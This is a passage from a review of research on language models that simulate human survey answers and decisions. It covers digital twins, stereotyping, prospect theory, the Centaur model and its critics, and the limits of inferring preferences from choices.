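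The evidence for stereotyping has a similar weakness. Twins with full records were only 0.132 away from the demographic personas, about half their distance from the real people. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relied heavily on demographic details. But a twin would also stay close to the demographic prediction if it made good use of a record that was only weakly informative.

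Representation bias means the twins were more accurate for some groups than for others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Part of the political difference could arise because people with strong views give more extreme answers, and any predictor that avoids extreme answers will miss those by more. That explanation works less well for education and income.

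The twins also showed what the researchers call ideological biases. They were more likely than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and found targeted advertising less intrusive. Biases like these would shift the overall result of a survey about technology or public services, as well as individual answers.

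The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins tended to answer factual questions correctly and to choose as a better-informed and more careful reasoner would. They did show a strong default effect (the tendency to keep a preselected option) in a well-known experiment, but not in a newly designed one. Success on a famous experiment may therefore reflect descriptions of it in the model's training data.

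Experts did not anticipate these differences well. The researchers asked 68 people, mainly scholars and managers, to predict average results for humans and twins in five of the experiments. The average treatment effect for humans fell inside the 95% confidence interval of the experts' predictions in all five, but the effect for twins fell outside it in three.

### Retrieving related answers

If most of a long record is irrelevant, selecting the relevant parts might help. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, using the LISS panel, which repeatedly surveys the same Dutch households. In one task, the model had to predict how 500 sampled people answered the panel's regular questions on subjects such as health, work and politics in 2023. Each person's record contained their answers to one-off surveys before 2023.

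They compared two ways of finding related answers. Lexical retrieval looks for earlier questions that share words with the new ones. Semantic retrieval turns every question into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a batch of new questions, the relevance of an earlier answer j is

scoreⱼ = Σ cos(eⱼ, e_q), summed over the new questions q,

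where e is an embedding and the cosine is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction. The earlier answers with the highest scores go into the prompt, along with the person's background details and a profile that GPT-5.4 wrote from their past answers.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | not run | not run |
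| Background details | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Background and profile | 52.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| With lexical retrieval | 52.9% | 53.6% | 51.0% |
| With semantic retrieval | 53.1% | 53.4% | 51.0% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the person's exact answer. Adding retrieval to the profile raised the score by about one point. Giving GPT-5.4 the full set of information raised its score by 5.3 points compared with giving it nothing about the person. That no-information score is an easier baseline to beat than predicting the most common human answer.

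The distributions of answers improved more clearly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between GPT-5.4's answers and the human ones fell from 0.530 with no information about the person to 0.375 with background details and 0.306 with semantic retrieval. However, when the researchers grouped people by similar answers, the simulated groups matched the human groups no better than chance in nearly all settings. A market researcher who wants to divide customers into types could therefore get plausible totals for each question and still find the wrong types.

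### Using data that already exist

Twin-2K-500 was a purpose-built dataset, but many organisations already hold years of survey answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has run for 41 years and has more than 900 answers per person in its 2023 wave. They tested three open-weight models on 183 questions kept out of the prompts.

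The researchers ranked the questions by normalised entropy to decide which answers to include in the prompt. Normalised entropy is the entropy of people's answers divided by the maximum possible for that number of options. A yes/no question that 95% of people answer the same way scores 0.29, while one that splits people evenly scores 1. An answer to the evenly split question usually reveals more about a person. Accuracy and correlation both rose as the prompt included more of the ranked questions, but adding the last quarter improved them only slightly and greatly increased the cost.

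With the full set of questions, every model was more accurate when given the original questions and answers than when given a narrative summary. The mega-study's summary, however, lost almost nothing, perhaps because it kept exact test scores. Having the models reason before answering improved the correlation but not the accuracy, much as longer records did in the mega-study.

Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the best correlation, 0.590. That correlation is about three times the mega-study's, but the test was probably easier. The held-out questions came from the same panel as the record, and one answer often implies another on subjects such as work and family. The mega-study asked people about new situations.

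### Learning which answers matter

Retrieval relies on similar questions being the useful ones. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) instead used people's actual choices to learn which parts of a record help. The task, taken from Twin-2K-500, was to predict whether a person would buy a given product at a given price.

A language model first read the product questions, without the answers, and proposed six traits that might affect the decisions. For each trait, it collected the relevant answers from a person's record. The researchers then measured how much this evidence improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products:

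Δ = average of (accuracy with the evidence − accuracy without it).

The two traits that passed this test were restraint in spending, based on four earlier answers, and a preference for distinctive brands, based on three. The model then wrote a rule for when each trait should affect a prediction. For instance, a preference for distinctive brands should count against a clearly mainstream product but not imply a willingness to pay more.

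The researchers tested the finished prompt on 30 other people and 20 other products, and scored the predictions against two rounds of human answers. With GPT-5.4-nano, replacing the full record with the seven answers and the rule raised accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round and from 55.8% to 62.6% in the other. People repeated their own answers 85.0% of the time. Larger models that read the full record scored between 58.6% and 60.8%, so for this task selecting the evidence better helped at least as much as using a larger model.

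Most of the accuracy still came from knowledge of the products. The researchers trained a small decision tree on product features and the seven personal answers, using the choices of the first 20 people. It was right 65.8% of the time, and its predictions did not change when they swapped the personal answers between people. The tree was more accurate than the language model without using anything about the person. A second tree, which received scores on the two traits, was right 68.5% of the time, and its accuracy fell by 3.3 points after shuffling. The trees had the advantage of learning directly from human choices, but the comparison shows how little of a score above 60% may depend on the individual.

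The method also has to find suitable traits again for each kind of task. On a set of cognitive-bias questions, it had no detectable benefit over a prompt with no information about the person.

### Describing a person with a few numbers

*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reduces the description to a short list of trait scores, called a type vector. The vector (2, 4) might mean "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". The researchers give GPT-4.1 this profile and the rules of an economic game, and record its choice. With five traits and five levels for each, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible profiles.

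Their data came from a platform for classroom experiments and covered ten roles in games about risk, bargaining and cooperation. For each of 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, they searched for the profile that brought the model's choices closest to that person's. The median error fell from 28.8% of the range of possible choices without a profile to 13.2% with the best single trait.

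The search chose the profile after seeing the person's choices, so that improvement does not show that the model understood the trait. Any word that makes the model's choices vary gives the search more options. To check this, the researchers tried traits with no plausible connection to the games, such as a liking for the colour orange or for the smell of old books. Even one of these reduced the error substantially. The economic traits did better than the irrelevant ones, and with two or more traits they also did better than the Big Five, so their meaning did have some effect.

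Predicting a person's choice in a new game is a better test. The researchers chose each person's profile using all but one of the games the person had played, then used it to predict the choice in the remaining game. The type vectors' error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the same game, compared with 1.43 times for a randomly chosen person's choice and 1.73 times for a random guess. The 1.11 figure somewhat understates the error, because the researchers used whichever number of traits worked best for each game.

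As with the personality scores, a randomly chosen person is a weak baseline. If its error is again about 41% larger than that of the mean, predicting the mean choice for everyone would have a relative error of about 1.43/1.41, or 1.01, which is lower than the type vectors' 1.11. This estimate is rough because choices in these games often cluster at particular values, such as an even split. Type vectors may be more useful for exploring which traits could explain behaviour, the purpose Jackson and colleagues emphasise, than for predicting a particular person's choice.

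### A company's behavioural model

A developer can also train a model to use trait scores. OMGene, a company that collects psychological data through an app, describes such a model in its own report, *Decoding the Human Factor* by Yellin, Ezra and colleagues (2026). The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to use a profile of up to 74 traits to predict how a person responded to dilemmas about trust, conflict and rule-breaking. They tested it on dilemmas that were not in the training data.

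| Traits in the profile | Original Llama | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | OMGene's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.7% | 46.4% | 48.0% |
| 20 | 42.7% | 46.0% | 62.2% |
| 74 | 42.7% | 46.8% | 62.8% |

Adding more traits to the profile improved the fine-tuned model but hardly affected the others. Yellin and colleagues conclude that a model can use only so much of a profile through prompting alone.

The result is promising, but it has another possible explanation. The report says the test dilemmas were new, but not whether the people were. If the same people appeared in training, a long profile could be enough to identify someone, and the model could learn how that particular person tends to answer. Accuracy would then rise with the number of traits even if the model had learned nothing general about personality. A test on new people would settle this, but the dataset is proprietary, so outside researchers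 cannot easily run one.

Most questions had five options, so random guessing would score about 20%, but some answers were much more common than others. The original Llama's balanced accuracy, which gives every possible answer equal weight, was only 24%, close to the 20% that a model would get by giving the same answer every time. Its ordinary accuracy of about 43% may therefore be close to what a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

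### Labels and stereotypes

All these methods try to add something specific about the person, because a demographic label can be misleading. Text about a group often describes its typical member, or what outsiders think that member is like. A model prompted with the group's name may reproduce this description and miss the variety among real members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) make this objection in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. Peng and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that simulated answers are too uniform and too stereotypical.

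The way researchers get answers from a model can make the problem worse. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. A model that always gives each group's more likely answer would put support at 100% and 0%. The gap would grow from 30 points to 100, and all disagreement within the groups would disappear. Using the model's probabilities for each answer avoids this error, but only if those probabilities are accurate. Pew's digital twins also exaggerated differences between groups.

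Shor and colleagues found that their 18 models relied heavily on a person's political party for every policy issue they tested, with much less evidence that the models used other characteristics accurately. Party is a good predictor of many opinions, but the models treated it as more informative than it is. They were much less accurate for uncommon combinations such as Black Republicans, whose party and race may predict different answers. Companies often promote synthetic samples as a way to study hard-to-reach groups, but the samples may be least reliable for those groups.

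### Whether richer records reduce stereotyping

Supporters of digital twins reply that a detailed record can replace the stereotype with facts about the person. The mega-study offers little support for this, since full records hardly improved accuracy over demographic details. Park and colleagues found more favourable evidence using Claude Opus 5.5. They checked whether each simulation agreed more often with the real person or with a prediction based only on age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations built from a paragraph the participant wrote agreed more often with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points. Those built from interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the person, by 3.6 points.

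The richer records also made the simulated sample less stereotyped as a whole:

| Measure | Demographic details | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of the correlation between two items | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

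When the model had only demographic details, a simulated person's ideology predicted their other attitudes far too well, with a correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.26 in humans. With interviews and survey answers, the correlation fell to 0.38, closing about 60% of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may come from noise in people's answers instead of stereotyping. If both answers in a pair have a reliability of 0.76, the retest correlation for items with ordered answers, Spearman's correction raises the human correlation to about 0.34, which is close to 0.38 but still far below 0.57.

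Richer records also reduced some differences in accuracy between groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, and the gap between ideological groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2. The consistency of people's answers on the retest also differed by 5.2 points between ideological groups, so some of that gap may come from the people rather than the model. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and interviews without survey answers widened the gap by race.

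The benefit also depends on the task. In economic games, models made hyper-rational choices as often with rich records of a person as with demographic details. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a finding that personas did not improve individual predictions on Psych-201, a benchmark of human behaviour.

Adding detail to personas can make them more alike. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) asked a model the same questions about tastes and attitudes under many personas and compared the model's internal representations. These became more similar as the personas gained attributes. They were also more similar for personas from two large collections, Nemotron and PersonaHub, than for personas with only an age and a gender. This is indirect evidence of flattening, because similar internal representations do not always lead to similar answers.

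These results may be compatible with those of Park and colleagues, whose details came from real people. A model that writes a persona may fill it with the same stereotypes it would use to answer the questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that bias increased as personas contained more text written by a language model. Extra detail is therefore more likely to help when it comes from the person than when a model invents it.

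## Human error, noise and bias in choices

A detailed description of a person is of limited use if the model chooses more carefully than the person would, as the digital twins in the Columbia mega-study tended to do. Real people choose inconsistently, have predictable biases, and forget or overlook things that matter.

### Random noise

The usual formula for inconsistent choice is the softmax rule. If option i has value Vᵢ to a person, the probability of choosing it is

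pᵢ = exp(βVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βVⱼ).

β, which psychologists call the inverse temperature, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In the earlier choice between $40 for certain and a closed box worth $50 on average, someone who values every dollar equally and has a β of 0.1 opens the box with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.1 × 10)), or 73%. With a β of 0 the probability is 50%, and with a β of 0.5 it is over 99%. Mistakes are rarer when they lose more money on average. If the certain amount is only $10, the person with a β of 0.1 opens the box 98% of the time.

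This kind of noise doesn't cancel out in an average. Errors in a rating can go up or down, but when everyone prefers the box, the only possible error is to take the $40. A large population of such people would open the box 73% of the time, so a model that predicts 100% identifies their preference correctly but overestimates how often they act on it.

### Systematic bias

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes errors that go in a consistent direction. In this theory, people judge gains and losses from a reference point instead of their total wealth. With the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the value of a change of x dollars is

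v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss.

The exponent makes each further dollar matter a little less, and the factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. People also replace each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5%, which helps explain why people buy lottery tickets, while a 50% chance counts as only 42%.

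*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) quotes a pair of questions from the 1979 paper that illustrates both functions. In one, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between gaining another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of gaining another $1,000. In the other, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

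| | Certain option | Gamble | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After receiving $1,000 | v(500) = 237 | 0.42 × v(1,000) = 184 | Certain gain |
| After receiving $2,000 | v(−500) = −534 | 0.45 × v(−1,000) = −446 | Gamble |

Most people do choose this way. Yet in both questions the certain option leaves the person with $1,500, and the gamble leaves them with $1,000 or $2,000 at equal odds, so someone who maximises the expected utility of total wealth must choose the same way both times. A researcher can also put prospect-theory values into the softmax rule to allow for both bias and noise.

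### Limits of memory and attention

Some mistakes depend on how much a person has to keep in mind. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) uses data from an experiment in which people learned by trial and error which of three responses went with each stimulus. Their accuracy was 12.7 percentage points lower with six stimuli to learn than with two. A calculation that retained all the same feedback showed no such drop, so people's accuracy fell because of limited memory, not a lack of information.

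Psychologists often describe learning from feedback with the Rescorla–Wagner rule. After a reward r, the learner updates the value of the chosen option:

V ← V + α(r − V).

If the learning rate α is 0.5, the latest reward makes up half of the new value, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. Older rewards count for less even though they may still be informative. Whether this is an error depends on the standard used, because remembering everything takes effort, and a person may do well overall by making slightly worse choices with less effort.

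### An average that fits nobody

People differ in all these parameters, and averaging over them can produce behaviour that no individual shows. Suppose Ann values the box at $50. Ben's utility is the square root of the payoff, so he values it at $25. Both are fairly consistent, with a β of 0.5 per dollar. An experimenter offers them various certain amounts in place of the box:

| Certain amount | Ann opens the box | Ben opens the box | Average |
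|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| $30 | 100% | 8% | 54% |
| $45 | 92% | 0% | 46% |
| $60 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

A researcher who fits one set of parameters to the pooled choices will mistake the disagreement between Ann and Ben, who are each consistent, for noise. The averages resemble those of one person who values the box at $37.50 and is nearly indifferent between it and any amount from $30 to $45. But a single softmax chooser noisy enough to open the box 54% of the time at $30 would open it only 61% of the time at $15, where Ann and Ben almost always open it.

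### Predicting choices between gambles

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models allow for such departures from rational choice. They used 9,831 problems from choices13k, a large collection of human choices between two gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem. They asked five models to predict what a person would choose, with the models answering either immediately or after reasoning step by step. They correlated these predictions with the human choices and with the choice that has the higher expected value.

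| Model | Expected value, immediate | Expected value, step by step | Human choices, immediate | Human choices, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not run | 0.76 | not run | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's own choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions had a correlation of 0.94, close to what a calculator would give. When the researchers told GPT-4o to make the choice itself, as a simulated participant, the correlation was 0.90.

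Noise alone probably can't explain the human correlation. Correlation ignores scale, so noise that pulls every share towards 50% lowers the correlation less than one might expect. If people maximised expected value with softmax noise, and the differences in expected value between the gambles followed a bell curve, the correlation would still be about 0.8 or more, apart from sampling error. The rest of the gap suggests systematic biases, which the models' predictions largely left out.

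Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation with human choices for all four models tested with and without it, but it also increased the squared error for three of them. The predictions became all-or-nothing. If 60% of people choose a gamble, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.16, even though most people did choose the gamble.

Without reasoning, the models made mistakes that were often unlike human ones. GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers best fit a mixture in which it sometimes weighted payoffs by their probabilities and sometimes ignored the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people had actually chosen.

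### Inferring preferences from choices

The reverse task is to work out what someone wants from what they chose. A standard approach assumes that the person follows the softmax rule and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(u | c) = p(c | u) p(u) / p(c),

where u stands for the person's utilities and c for the choice.

Suppose sweet X is worth either 1 or 3 to someone, with equal probability, and every other sweet is worth 1. With β set to 1, a person who values X at 3 chooses it over a bag of two other sweets 73% of the time, and a person who values it at 1 does so 27% of the time. Seeing someone choose X over the bag therefore raises the probability that X is worth 3 to them from 50% to 73%. Seeing them choose X over one other sweet raises it only to 64%. The size of the increase depends on the assumed noise, and if β were 0, the probability would stay at 50%.

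Liu and colleagues repeated a psychology experiment built on this idea. In the original, participants saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a liking for X. The language models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers turned these comparisons into a ranking. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking and 0.95 with one based on the rational model. The human ranking correlated at 0.98 with the rational model. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, people departed further from the rational model and GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87.

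People therefore seem to interpret others as more rational than they really are, and the models make much the same inferences. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why a simulated participant can seem convincing to a human reader while predicting real choices badly. This is a reason not to judge a simulation by how realistic people find it.

### Human-like preferences and rational beliefs

Bini and colleagues found that some models do show human biases, depending on the question. They asked twelve models released in 2023 and 2024 16 classic psychology questions. Six were about preferences, such as the pair about gaining or losing $500. The other ten were about beliefs, such as how much to trust a small sample, and had answers that follow from probability theory. They collected 100 answers per question from each model and classed an answer as human-like if it was irrational in the same way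 as most people's answers.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers, of 6 | Belief questions with mostly rational answers, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Newer models and larger models both answered belief questions more rationally and preference questions less rationally, but the rise in human-like answers to preference questions was statistically significant only for newer models. The researchers conjecture that training on human feedback teaches models human tastes, while more data and computing power help them answer statistical questions correctly. They didn't test either explanation.

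A forecasting experiment found a similar pattern in beliefs. Models saw a chart of a series generated by xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ and predicted its next values. People tend to overestimate ρ, which means they expect recent highs and lows to last longer than they do. Smaller models made the same error when predicting one step ahead. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the true ρ at one step, but all three overestimated it on the harder task of predicting five steps ahead.

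These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues because the two studies set different tasks. A choice between two gambles with stated odds can be settled by calculation, much like a belief question, and the models did the calculation when they used step-by-step reasoning. Without that reasoning, the correlation between GPT-4o's answers and expected value was only 0.28. Bini and colleagues found a related pattern. A model's answer to a preference question was about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational when the model reported relying on analysis instead of intuition. This is consistent with the effect of step-by-step reasoning, although a model's report about its own reasoning is weak evidence of what it did.

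Familiarity may also matter. Kahneman and Tversky's questions, and the answers people usually give, appear in many textbooks. The choices13k problems combine payoffs and odds in thousands of different ways, and few have a well-known human answer. A model could therefore repeat a famous bias but fail to apply it to an unfamiliar gamble, as happened with the default effect in the Columbia mega-study.

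The studies also used different standards. Liu and colleagues compared choices with expected value, while Bini and colleagues compared them with expected utility, which allows for a dislike of risk. When testing for human-like answers, Bini and colleagues did not check whether the answers vary as people's do.

### Learning from human choices

Developers can try to correct an overly rational model by training it on people's actual choices. Marantz and Plonsky, in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on choices between gambles that had only verbal descriptions. In one example, option A pays 1 for certain and option B pays at least 2, so nobody who saw the numbers should take A. Participants read only that A was consistent and that B suited people who seek excitement, so choosing A was reasonable. On 100 new problems, the fine-tuned model picked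 the option most people preferred 87% of the time. It did better than methods that built in psychological theory. For gambles described in numbers, a combination of theory and machine learning still predicted better than the fine-tuned model.

Centaur is a much broader attempt. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text to create the Psych-101 dataset. It contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, on tasks from gambling to memory. Each transcript gives the instructions, then one participant's whole session, including every choice and any feedback.

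The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these texts. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small addition to each layer. If X is the layer's input and W its original weights, the output becomes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂,

where α here sets the strength of the addition. L₁ and L₂ are narrow matrices, joined by a dimension of only 8. For a W with 8,000 rows and columns, they hold 128,000 numbers instead of 64 million. The additions came to 0.15% of the model's parameters, and training took about five days on a single graphics processor. Only the tokens that recorded human responses counted towards the training objective, so the model learned to predict choices and not the wording of instructions.

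### Centaur's results

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments outside Psych-101, and compared it with the original Llama and with established cognitive models for each task, such as prospect theory and learning rules. The scores are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
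|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur assigned people's actual choices a geometric average probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. It predicted new people's choices better than the cognitive model in all but one experiment.

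The comparison favoured Centaur, though, because each cognitive model had one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adapt to each participant using their earlier choices in the prompt. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists normally fit cognitive models to each participant separately. The example of Ann and Ben shows how much adapting to the person can matter. When the certain amount is $30, a model that predicts the average of 54% for both of them scores 0.69, while one that distinguishes between them scores 0.13 without a better theory of how people choose.

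Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur with its own earlier choices as input instead of a person's. In the two-step task, which separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was rewarded, the simulated participants included both types and mixtures of them, as the human participants did. This is good evidence that Centaur doesn't just reproduce an average that fits nobody, at least on a task from its training data.

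### Prediction without the task

Several critics argue that Centaur predicts choices for the wrong reasons. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of Centaur's advantage to dependencies between successive choices, such as people's tendency to repeat their last choice.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed information from the prompt for the four tasks on which Centaur did best. Centaur still predicted choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced with a command to always answer "J". With only the sequence of past choices left in the prompt, it outperformed them on two of the four.

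Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions. The results with only past choices support the idea of a shortcut. Deleting the instructions is a weaker test, because the remaining text still described each trial and its payoff, and a person could guess much of the task from that. Telling Centaur to answer "J" is also a weaker test, because the instruction conflicts with the record of someone who didn't, and a good predictor of that person should follow the record. Centaur did best with the original prompt in every task, so the removed text did contribute to its predictions.

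Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur could produce human-like behaviour without human choices to guide it. They explain why good prediction does not guarantee this. Suppose someone makes 100 choices between two slot machines and switches once, after the better machine changes. A rule that predicts every choice will repeat the last is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it never switches when it generates the choices itself.

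In their version of this task, the better machine changed after 50 trials, and the comparison data came from a simulated learner, not from people. Centaur predicted the choices better than the original Llama did, but adapted less to the change when it played alone. In some runs it kept choosing the machine that had stopped paying. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, requires participants to discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. On this test, Centaur was worse than a specialised model at both predicting choices and playing.

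### Missing the change in exploration

The two groups disagree about the horizon task, which is in Psych-101. A participant makes four instructed choices between two slot machines, then either one or six free choices. With six, it makes sense to try the less familiar machine, since what they learn can guide later choices. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that its choices did not differ between the short and long games as people's do, which is possible even when total earnings match.

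Hou ran the same task on eight models, and the results show how a good overall score can hide the problem. Most were small models that return a quick decision with no written reasoning, including one called Jev. Another was Minitaur, the 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur. Three predicted human choices almost as well as a learning model that Hou had fitted to people on the same task:

| Model | Prediction score (lower is better) |
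|---|---|
| Learning model fitted to people | 0.400 |
| Nox | 0.408 |
| Minitaur | 0.409 |
| Jev | 0.414 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.693 |

When people had seen one machine more often than the other, their first free choice was the less familiar machine 10 percentage points more often in the long games than in the short ones. The eight models predicted changes ranging from a decrease of 0.5 points to an increase of 2.6.

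This failure barely affects the overall score. If the true shares were 45% in short games and 55% in long ones, a model that predicted 50% for both would score only about 0.005 worse on those choices, and they are a small part of the data. But the horizon task is designed to measure exactly this difference between short and long games.

The human data came from only six people, though the gap was statistically reliable for every model. Larger reasoning models may do better. On a small sample from the card-sorting test, Claude models that reasoned before answering were right about 65% of the time, compared with 19% to 43% for the open models in Hou's study.

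### Prediction and explanation

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues regard Psych-101 as a valuable resource but argue that Centaur has not faced severe tests, lacks the basic limits of a human mind, and would explain nothing even if it behaved like one. For example, according to news coverage quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur recalled up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven. It could also respond with a time of one millisecond when prompted about reaction times.

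These failures matter to anyone who wants to try out a new experiment on Centaur, because they show that training on millions of human choices did not give it a human memory. They matter less for tasks close to the training data, where the recorded choices already reflect the effects of forgetting.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that such a model could fit data from any source, human or not, because it proposes no mechanism of thought. Binz and colleagues' paper partly answers this. They call Centaur a step towards a theory, not a theory itself, and they used it to improve a simple rule for how people choose between two products with expert ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, then revised the rule to account for them. The new rule fitted the data as well as Centaur and was still easy to understand. They also tested Centaur on non-human data. In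 a set of economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy and those of an artificial agent with only 35%. Centaur still lacks a human memory, but the product example shows that an opaque predictor can help researchers find an explanation.

### Bias under mental load

A model that captures how people's limits produce their mistakes should also predict when those mistakes get worse. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, ran a preregistered test with 1,648 people. Each person talked to a chatbot and then faced one of six classic decisions. Three tested framing effects, in which the way options are described changes the choice, and three tested status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place. Before the decision, some people answered simple yes-or-no questions. Others had to compare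 performers whose fees and ratings the chatbot defined in terms of one another, and remember the last performer's details.

The harder conversation strengthened two of the framing effects and left status quo bias about the same. The researchers then gave language models each person's demographic details and conversation, and asked them to predict that person's decision. The table shows the size of the bias for the four decisions on which people were clearly biased in at least one condition. The measure, Cohen's h, compares two percentages and has a maximum of 3.14. GPT-4.1 received a plain instruction to act as a participant.

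| Decision | People, easy talk | People, hard talk | GPT-4.1, easy talk | GPT-4.1, hard talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice, framing | 0.21 | 0.73 | 1.77 | 2.45 |
| Car or public transport, framing | 0.23 | 0.57 | 2.22 | 1.98 |
| Budget, status quo | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.89 |
| College job, status quo | 0.46 | 0.58 | 2.78 | 2.77 |

GPT-4.1 was biased in the same cases as people, but usually far more strongly. For the college job, people's bias was roughly as large as a shift from 50% to 72% choosing an option, while GPT-4.1's was closer to a shift from 1% to 99%. One likely reason is that the researchers set the temperature to zero, which can turn a slight preference into a nearly unanimous choice.

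Pilli and Nallur say in their abstract that the predictions reproduced the effect of load, but the evidence for this is thin. GPT-4.1 gave the best match when instructed to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the human and simulated changes (p = 0.07). This correlation is based on six decisions and comes from one of 21 combinations of model and prompt. Across that many combinations, chance alone would be expected to produce one or two correlations that strong, whether positive or negative. GPT-5 had a correlation of −0.77 with the plain instruction. The instruction to be biased also made GPT-4.1 show biases on decisions where people had none.

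For two of the decisions, including the conversation improved GPT-4.1's accuracy on individual choices, from 47% to 63% for one and from 62% to 76% for the other. But accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced people's replies with random text, so the gain came from the chatbot's side of the conversation rather than from learning about the person.

### Preferences or mistakes

Even a perfect predictor of choices would leave open which of them were mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a strong version of this in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe a person with a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. An observer sees at most the resulting policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation:

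π = p(R).

Many different pairs of p and R produce the same policy. Suppose someone always takes the $40 and leaves the box. She may be fully rational and dislike risk. She may want as much money as possible on average but misjudge the odds. She may want as little money as possible but always choose the opposite of what she wants. Or she may have no preference and take whatever is on the left. More observations can rule out particular versions of these explanations. For instance, moving the $40 to the right would test whether she always takes what is on the left. But any complete record of behaviour could still have come from a rational person, a person who always acts against her own preferences, or a person with no preferences.

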